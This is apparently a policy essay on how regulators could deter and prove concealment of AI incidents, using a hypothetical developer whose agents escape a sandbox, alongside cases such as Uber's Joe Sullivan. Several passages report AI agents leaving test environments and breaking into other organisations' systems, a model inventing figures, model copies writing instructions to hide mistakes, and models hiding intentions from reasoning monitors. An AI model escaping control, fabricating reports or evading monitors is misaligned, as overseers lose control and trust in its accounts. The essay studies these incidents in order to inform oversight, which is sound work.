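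Cartels differ from a single AI developer because their members can betray one another. Suppose two companies have fixed prices, each faces a $100 million fine, and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding out without a confession. If neither would ever confess, each expects to pay $10 million. Now suppose the first to confess pays nothing, and each company thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will confess. A company that stays silent now expects to pay $37 million, because the offer of leniency to the other company has made detection more likely.

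Ostrel has no partner that might report first. It gets the discount if it reports an escape, but if it stays silent, the discount doesn't make anyone else more likely to report. Offering developers the same terms would therefore probably achieve less than Miller's figures suggest.

A regulator could give people inside a company a reason to report before their colleagues do. If the law made both Ostrel's engineer and its vice-president personally liable for hiding the escape but spared the first to come forward, each would have to worry that the other would report first. This would work only if several people knew what had happened and at least some of them faced a penalty.

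Even among cartels, the prospect of being caught seems to prompt much of the self-reporting. By one estimate, 80% to 90% of applications for leniency in the United States came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation.

### Asking for an outright lie

Researchers studying real companies see only the failures that come to light, but in a laboratory the experimenter knows about every accident. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, had 115 people, mostly students at the University of Queensland, each run an imaginary business for 30 rounds. Participants could pay to make an accident less likely. After an accident, they had a 50% chance of an inspection and a fine of 15 Australian dollars. In the last 20 rounds, they could instead report the accident and pay $12.

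Reporting an accident cost more than staying silent, which cost only $7.50 on average. The experiment tested whether people would report anyway, and whether the way they were asked mattered. Half the participants could choose whether to report. The others had to file a form after every accident stating whether they had had one. Both groups faced the same fines and chance of inspection, but the second group could hide an accident only by lying on the form.

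Before this, everyone had marked their own puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins, believing nobody would check until they had left. A third took more than they had earned.

| Participants | Accidents reported when reporting was optional | Accidents reported when a form was compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 20% |
| Those who had taken extra money | 5% | 18% |
| Those who had not | 13% | 21% |

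People reported twice as often when the alternative was to lie. The overall difference was only marginally significant in a simple comparison, but it held up after adjusting for age, attitude to risk and other characteristics. The effect was clearest among people who had taken extra coins. That is encouraging for a regulator, which most needs to influence dishonest people.

An AI law could easily use this effect by requiring an executive to answer yes or no every quarter to whether any agent had left its test environment, rather than relying on developers to volunteer incidents. Hiding an incident would then require a false statement, which is easier to prove than concealment. But four fifths of accidents in the compulsory group still went unreported, and the participants were students with a few dollars at stake, not a company facing a $50 million loss and advised by lawyers.

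In the same experiment, participants chose the riskiest option, which made an accident certain, in 33% of the rounds with reporting and 23% of the rounds without it. Reporting may have made them less careful, but the rounds with reporting always came second, so they may just have grown bolder with practice.

Friesen and Gangadharan also describe an experiment by Stranlund and colleagues on a market in pollution permits that companies could save for later. High penalties for holding too few permits had little effect. The main difficulty was getting participants to report their emissions truthfully, since those who understate their emissions never appear to be short of permits. This supports penalizing lies separately from failures, though it doesn't show how large the penalty for lying should be.

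### Checks and tips

*Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting* reports on a field experiment with 599 applicants for welfare benefits in 26 Indonesian villages, who had to declare what they owned. Warning applicants that somebody might verify their answers made them less likely to leave things out, while asking them to pledge honesty made no significant difference. Companies may respond differently from households, but the result suggests that a developer's signed promise of candour would have little effect if nobody were going to check it.

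Employees can raise the chance of detection too. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publishes press releases about some of the employers it penalises. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that tips from workers at nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15% after a release. The increase was larger if the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme, and in counties where employees had stronger legal protection. More tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

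That is a useful effect for something as cheap as a press release, but it would not greatly change the calculation for Ostrel. If every hidden failure that came to light did so through a tip, 15% more tips would raise the detection probability from 10% to 11.5%. The extra penalty needed to make Ostrel report would then fall from $459 million to about $392 million.

### Hidden accidents in China

China's workplace safety rules come closer than most to punishing companies more harshly for lying about an accident than for the accident itself. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (English text from China Daily, 2021) requires the person in charge of a business to report an accident immediately and truthfully, and forbids concealing it, misreporting it or delaying the report. Separate rules issued in 2007 by the State Council, China's cabinet, fine a company between 1 million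 and 5 million yuan for hiding or misreporting an accident, and fine the people responsible between 60% and 100% of a year's income.

Under the 2021 law, a company at fault for an ordinary accident (one with fewer than three deaths) pays between 300,000 and 1 million yuan. The smallest fine for hiding the accident is as large as the biggest fine for causing it. If both fines were at their maximum and publicity cost nothing, reporting would be cheaper than hiding whenever the chance of discovery was above about 17%. The personal penalty also applies to the manager who decides whether to report.

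For disasters, the order reverses, and the fine for the accident can far exceed the fine for hiding it. According to Rödl & Partner's *Safety First*, the 2021 amendment raised the maximum fine for particularly serious violations from 20 million to 100 million yuan, while hiding one adds only 5 million. A company facing the full 100 million would save money on average by hiding the disaster unless the chance of discovery was above about 95%, although managers also risk prison if their silence delays a rescue. Raising the fine for failure without raising the penalty for hiding has given companies the most reason to hide the worst accidents.

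Nobody seems to have measured whether the fines for hiding accidents make Chinese companies more honest. The best-known evidence is about officials. In 2004 the government gave each province a "death ceiling" for several kinds of accident, and exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotions. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that in every category, reported death totals were far more likely to fall just below the ceiling than just above it. If a province's ceiling were 400, for example, a final count of 398 would be far more likely than one of 402. Real safety improvements would not produce such a sharp break at an arbitrary number, so officials were probably adjusting the figures.

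Provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives reported larger falls in deaths. Some of the decline may have been real, but the officials who benefited from low death counts could also influence those counts.

The study shows that a penalty attached to the reported number encourages people to change the number. It does not show that penalties for concealment fail, because it does not compare heavier penalties with lighter ones. But it suggests that a heavy fine for hiding an accident might achieve little in such a system, because a company is unlikely to fear exposure by officials whose own careers depend on the accident staying hidden. An AI agency would have the same conflict of interest if legislators judged it by how few incidents developers reported.

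### The penalty nobody has isolated

Lawmakers rarely change only the penalty for hiding. Denmark's penalty for not reporting air incidents came with a promise to protect people who reported them. The securities regulator's 2010 reforms changed the rewards for cooperation but left the penalty for lying the same. Friesen and Gangadharan kept every fine the same for both groups, so their result shows the effect of having to lie, not the effect of a harsher penalty for lying.

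Their experiment could easily be adapted to compare larger fines with more frequent inspections. With a 50% chance of inspection, the fine for a denied accident would have to rise from $15 to $24 for lying to cost as much as honesty on average. One group could face that fine, while another kept the $15 fine but had an 80% chance of inspection, which has the same effect. If people cared only about the expected penalty, both groups would report equally often. Becker's evidence on ordinary crime suggests that the second group would report more.

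Such an experiment would still leave out things a company can do and a student cannot, such as paying to destroy evidence or deciding not to read its logs. The expected penalty for hiding depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught. For now, the case for a heavier penalty rests on that calculation and on indirect evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught. A regulator choosing between a higher maximum fine and more inspectors would have better evidence for hiring the inspectors.

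## How could a regulator catch and prove deception by an AI developer?

More inspectors would find more hidden failures, but an unreported failure doesn't prove deception. The company could say that it didn't know about the escape, or that its description was fair. To punish deception, a regulator has to show what particular people at the company knew when they wrote the report or let the deadline pass.

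### What the regulator has to prove

To prove concealment, the regulator must show that the company had a duty to speak. The state AI laws impose one for only a few kinds of incident, but a regulator can often create one by asking a question. If California's attorney general subpoenaed Ostrel's records of every agent that had left its test environment, Ostrel would have to answer, even if no law had required it to report the escape. The regulator doesn't need to show such a duty to prove a false statement, because a company that chooses to speak must be truthful.

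The fact also has to be material, which in dealings with an agency means roughly that it could have influenced the agency's decision. It is material that Ostrel's agents copied a file of passwords, because the agency might have warned the booking company if it had known. Whether they copied it at two or three in the morning is usually immaterial.

Scienter, meaning knowledge or intent, is the hardest element to prove because it concerns a person's state of mind. Courts usually infer it from circumstantial evidence, such as an email about the escape or a draft report from which somebody deleted a mention of it. An AI developer's logs may record everything its AI agents did without showing whether any employee read them.

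### Three hard cases

Suppose Ostrel tests a model 200 times, and in six runs its agents try a forbidden route to the internet. The engineers disagree about whether the agents understood that the route was forbidden. Ostrel tells the state that its tests found "no clear evidence" of loss of control. To prove deception, the regulator would have to show that the people who chose those words didn't believe them, or knew the statement was misleading without the six runs.

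Real developers have to make similar judgements. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in its July report on its break-ins, blamed the test set-up more than the models, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. The July judgement looks honest, and a law that punished it would discourage companies from making such revisions. A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring figures alongside descriptions. If Ostrel had to report "six of 200 runs", its choice of adjective would matter less.

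In the second case, one team knows about a failure and another writes the report. Ostrel's security engineers close the open route, while its compliance staff, who never hear of it, tell the state that no agent has escaped. American courts disagree about whether they can combine several employees' knowledge to prove a company's guilty state of mind, and many refuse to in fraud cases. Boeing's acquitted pilot similarly argued that engineers hadn't told him how the software had changed.

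According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a team inside OpenAI noticed problematic behaviour by its agents as early as late May, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, but its warning did not lead to an adequate response. A law could require a named executive to put the same written question to the head of every team that runs agents, and to certify the answers. If the security chief falsely answered no, the regulator would know who had lied, and if the executive never asked, the certificate would be false.

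In the third case, Ostrel has an AI system read the logs and draft the report, and the system writes the false sentence. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an OpenAI model that failed to find some earnings data, made up nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart. During the training of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model put instructions to conceal mistakes in the summaries they used to continue their work, and often followed those instructions.

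If Ostrel's system left out the escape in this way, the company would not have lied, because no person knew the report was false. But an executive who signed the report without checking it, knowing that such systems invent things, might be reckless enough for a court to find scienter. A law could require staff to check each factual claim against the logs and keep the instructions they gave the system. An instruction to leave out the escape would be better evidence than prosecutors usually get.

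### Good faith and free speech

Ostrel could rely on California's good-faith exception only if its statement was reasonable, so it would have to show what it had checked before making the statement. That gives Ostrel a reason to record its tests and its engineers' doubts, although it could also fill its files with reassuring memos.

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. By that standard, Ostrel's chief executive might mislead investors by saying that the sandbox seemed secure without mentioning that nobody had tested it.

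The First Amendment's protection of free speech gives companies more room to challenge penalties for what they tell the public than for what they tell regulators. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, but the lead opinion distinguished it from laws against fraud, perjury and lying to officials. A fine for a false incident report is therefore fairly safe, while one for a false remark on a podcast would be easier to challenge, particularly if the speaker wasn't trying to sell anything.

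Developers could also challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech. A developer might make the same argument against having to give its opinion of catastrophic risk. A duty to report facts, such as when an agent escaped and what it copied, would be easier to defend.

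### The cost of mistakes

Economic models of self-reporting often assume that regulators never punish the innocent. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015), for example, assumes that an investigation may clear a guilty company but never convicts an innocent one. But wrongful findings can make a heavy penalty for deception useless.

In the earlier example, Ostrel loses $51 million if it reports an escape, and a hidden escape has a 10% chance of coming to light. An extra penalty of $459 million for deception makes the expected cost of hiding $51 million too. But if courts wrongly treat 5% of honest reports as deceptive, perhaps because the first account was incomplete, the expected cost of reporting rises to $74 million, so Ostrel hides the escape. The extra penalty would have to double to $918 million to make the two costs equal again. If the error rate were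 10%, no penalty would be large enough, because every increase would raise the expected cost of reporting as much as the expected cost of hiding.

A stricter standard of evidence prevents some of these mistakes but lets more liars go unpunished. The table compares hypothetical standards using the same figures for Ostrel.

| Standard of evidence | Liars punished, among those whose failures come to light | Honest reporters wrongly punished | Extra penalty needed |
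|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | None | $918m |
| Loose, with few mistakes | 90% | 1% | $574m |
| Loose, with more mistakes | 90% | 5% | $1,148m |

On these figures, the loose standard works better only if it wrongly punishes fewer than 4% of honest reporters. Wrongful punishments matter so much because every company that reports a failure risks one, while only a tenth of the companies that hide a failure go to court.

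American prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a regulator seeking a civil fine usually has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. Many states require fraud to be proved by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two. An AI law could use that standard for its largest fines and the ordinary civil standard for late or careless reports.

### What outsiders can see

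Even developers don't see everything their agents do. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases, and it took six weeks to catch the instructions about concealing mistakes. Anthropic's first search of its test records missed one of four incidents, and its after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all use of its models inside the company. OpenAI has said reviewing its agents' logs will take months. These figures come from the developers and concern particular runs and searches, so they don't measure how much of either company's activity goes unwatched.

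If a monitor checks a random 20% of samples and makes no mistakes, it has a 20% chance of catching a failure that occurs once. If the failure occurs in ten samples, the chance of catching it at least once is about 89%. A company is therefore most likely to miss rare failures.

Low coverage also gives a dishonest company an excuse. If Ostrel saw the escape and kept quiet, it could later say that its monitors missed it, which would be plausible if they checked only a fifth of what its agents did. A record that a named engineer opened an alert about the escape would disprove that claim, so alert records may be more useful to a regulator than the agents' own logs.

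Outsiders have found some failures without the developers' help. Transluce, a research organisation, examined public records from a website-scanning service and found that AI agents had probed other organisations' systems in March 2026, two months earlier than previously known. Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of its own and reported that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of them, or about 8%, though it had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Regulators cannot calculate a similar rate from OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control without knowing how many runs the company carried out.

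### Subpoenas, records and auditors

Subpoenas work best when the regulator knows what to ask for. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, but an agency that doesn't know which documents exist can't easily tell what is missing from such a response. A law that required developers to keep specified records would help, because the regulator could punish a developer for a missing record without proving why it was missing. For Ostrel, those records might include each alert, the name of whoever opened it, and every draft of a report to the state.

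Developers can make their records less informative without destroying anything. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for writing down bad intentions. The models hid their intentions and went on misbehaving. A regulator could require developers to disclose any training that rewards or penalises this written reasoning, since a log with no signs of misbehaviour might otherwise mean only that the model had learned to leave them out.

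Outside auditors will soon see more of these records. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The agreement follows voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in September.

How much the auditors can find depends on their access. Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels. They describe the lowest as the best current practice, and at that level auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth. Unless the six companies' first audits go well beyond current practice, they are more likely to find careless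 errors than a well-planned lie.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Lawmakers could borrow from American securities law, which forbids public companies' officers and directors from misleading the company's auditors. If an AI law had the same rule, lying to an auditor to hide the escape would be an offence even if Ostrel never spoke to the regulator.

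Victims can contradict a developer's account, as Hugging Face could have done if OpenAI had denied the attack. But they see only the failures that affect them, and sometimes miss even those. Hugging Face's security software, for example, recognised the attack but failed to alert the staff on call. A law could require developers to notify every organisation whose systems their agents have entered, as OpenAI has been doing with dozens of organisations. The regulator could then check a developer's report against what it had told the victims.

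### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose failures that no victim would notice. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The table uses ranges to allow for cases where the facts were unclear.

| Among the 30 whistleblowers | Share |
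|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had moral reasons, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported anonymously | 13% |
| Received death threats | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. An AI developer may therefore have a chance to correct or report a failure before an employee goes to the regulator.

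The sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing and became known for it. Beri and Baker think this is why few of the reports were anonymous, since a named whistleblower makes a better story. Their cases also cannot show how people who speak up differ from the larger number who stay silent.

Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a reward of 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, roughly what the SEC pays. With that reward, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 for a single violation of California's law, which might not make up for a damaged career. For a $459 million penalty, the reward would be between $46 million and $138 million. If the law gives whistleblowers a share, a heavy penalty for deception can therefore make detection more likely as well as increase what a developer loses if caught.

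The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or substantial dangers to the public. It would not pay them for information. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements against them, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The Act was still a bill in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

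Gitau and colleagues support the bill but found several gaps in it. The bill does not cover reports that a company broke a state law, so an engineer who said that Ostrel had breached SB 53 would have to rely on California's own protection. An employee who reported a danger would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, which gives the company an easy defence. Outside testers of a developer's models would often be unprotected, although they may be the first to see that the company has misreported its results. The bill would not fine companies for retaliating, and Gitau and colleagues proposed fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

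### Should the company or the person pay?

A penalty on the company gives its directors a reason to supervise staff, but the person who decides to hide a failure may pay none of it. Angelucci and Han modelled this problem by pairing each employer with an employee, who can benefit himself by doing something that harms everyone else, such as skipping a tedious safety rule. The employer can tolerate this or prevent it by paying more for good behaviour. After an accident, the regulator sometimes investigates.

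Suppose a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of conviction, which would cost the company $100 million and the employee $1 million. Angelucci and Han's results imply two reporting schemes:

- If the employee confesses, he pays nothing and the company pays $10.1 million.
- If the company catches and reports the employee, it pays $10 million and he pays the full $1 million.

In the first scheme, a company that wants silence must promise to pay the employee's fine if he is convicted, at an expected cost of $100,000. Silence then costs it an expected $10.1 million, the same as confessing. In the second, the company loses nothing on average by reporting, so its threat to report employees is believable. Angelucci and Han noted that real schemes often spare guilty employees instead when their company reports.

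The model fits the engineer who left Ostrel's route open better than the vice-president who hides the escape partly for the company's sake. It also assumes that the public can see the accident and knows which company may have caused it, which is often untrue of AI accidents.

Prosecutors seldom reach senior executives, so a company's penalty matters to its executives mainly through the shares they own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* summarises a model of this by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki. Suppose an executive commits a crime for which the company, if caught, would be fined $100 million. The executive owns 1% of the company, and the chance of discovery is 10%. If the crime is discovered, the executive also has a 10% chance of being prosecuted, which would cost them $5 million. The executive's expected cost is then $150,000. If the fine falls to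 $10 million for companies that report, the company may start to investigate itself. If that raises the chance of discovery to 50%, the executive's expected cost doubles to $300,000. With the same chance of discovery but no fine at all, it would be $250,000. Reducing the fine for companies that report can therefore deter executives more than waiving it entirely.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is the best-known executive convicted of hiding the kind of failure that also happens at AI developers. Uber hired him in April 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a 2014 hack. In November 2016 hackers accessed Uber's data again. Uber paid them $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards people who find security flaws, and had them delete the data and sign a confidentiality agreement. Uber did not tell the commission until 2017,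 when a new chief executive took over, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

A jury found Sullivan guilty in 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision, which The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* explains as knowing of a felony and concealing it. Prosecutors wanted a prison sentence, but in May 2023 the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Uber, which had reported the breach and cooperated. The company therefore got leniency while an employee was criminally punished, much as in Angelucci and Han's second scheme.

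Sullivan's lawyers say in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026) that 31 other employees knew about the breach, including two in-house lawyers and the chief executive at the time, who approved the payment. They add that prosecutors never showed that Sullivan lied to the commission or destroyed evidence, and that the judge saw the payment as part of solving the problem. If 32 people could keep the breach from the commission for about a year, a regulator cannot assume that a secret will leak just because many people know it.

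Sullivan argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he had a duty to disclose the breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). He also argued that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the investigation. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in March 2025, in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), and refused that November to rehear the case. The Justice Department had accepted in May 2024, while the appeal was pending, that the law requires such a link. It still opposed Supreme Court review, as MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

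Prosecutors might find it harder to convict Ostrel's vice-president than Sullivan. Misprision requires somebody to have committed a felony, as Uber's hackers had. If nobody told Ostrel's agents to break into the booking company, there may be no felony to conceal. The obstruction law that Sullivan broke applies only while a federal proceeding is pending. It could cover an executive who kept an escape secret from the Federal Trade Commission's current inquiry into AI companies, but not an executive who did so before any federal agency had begun to investigate the company.
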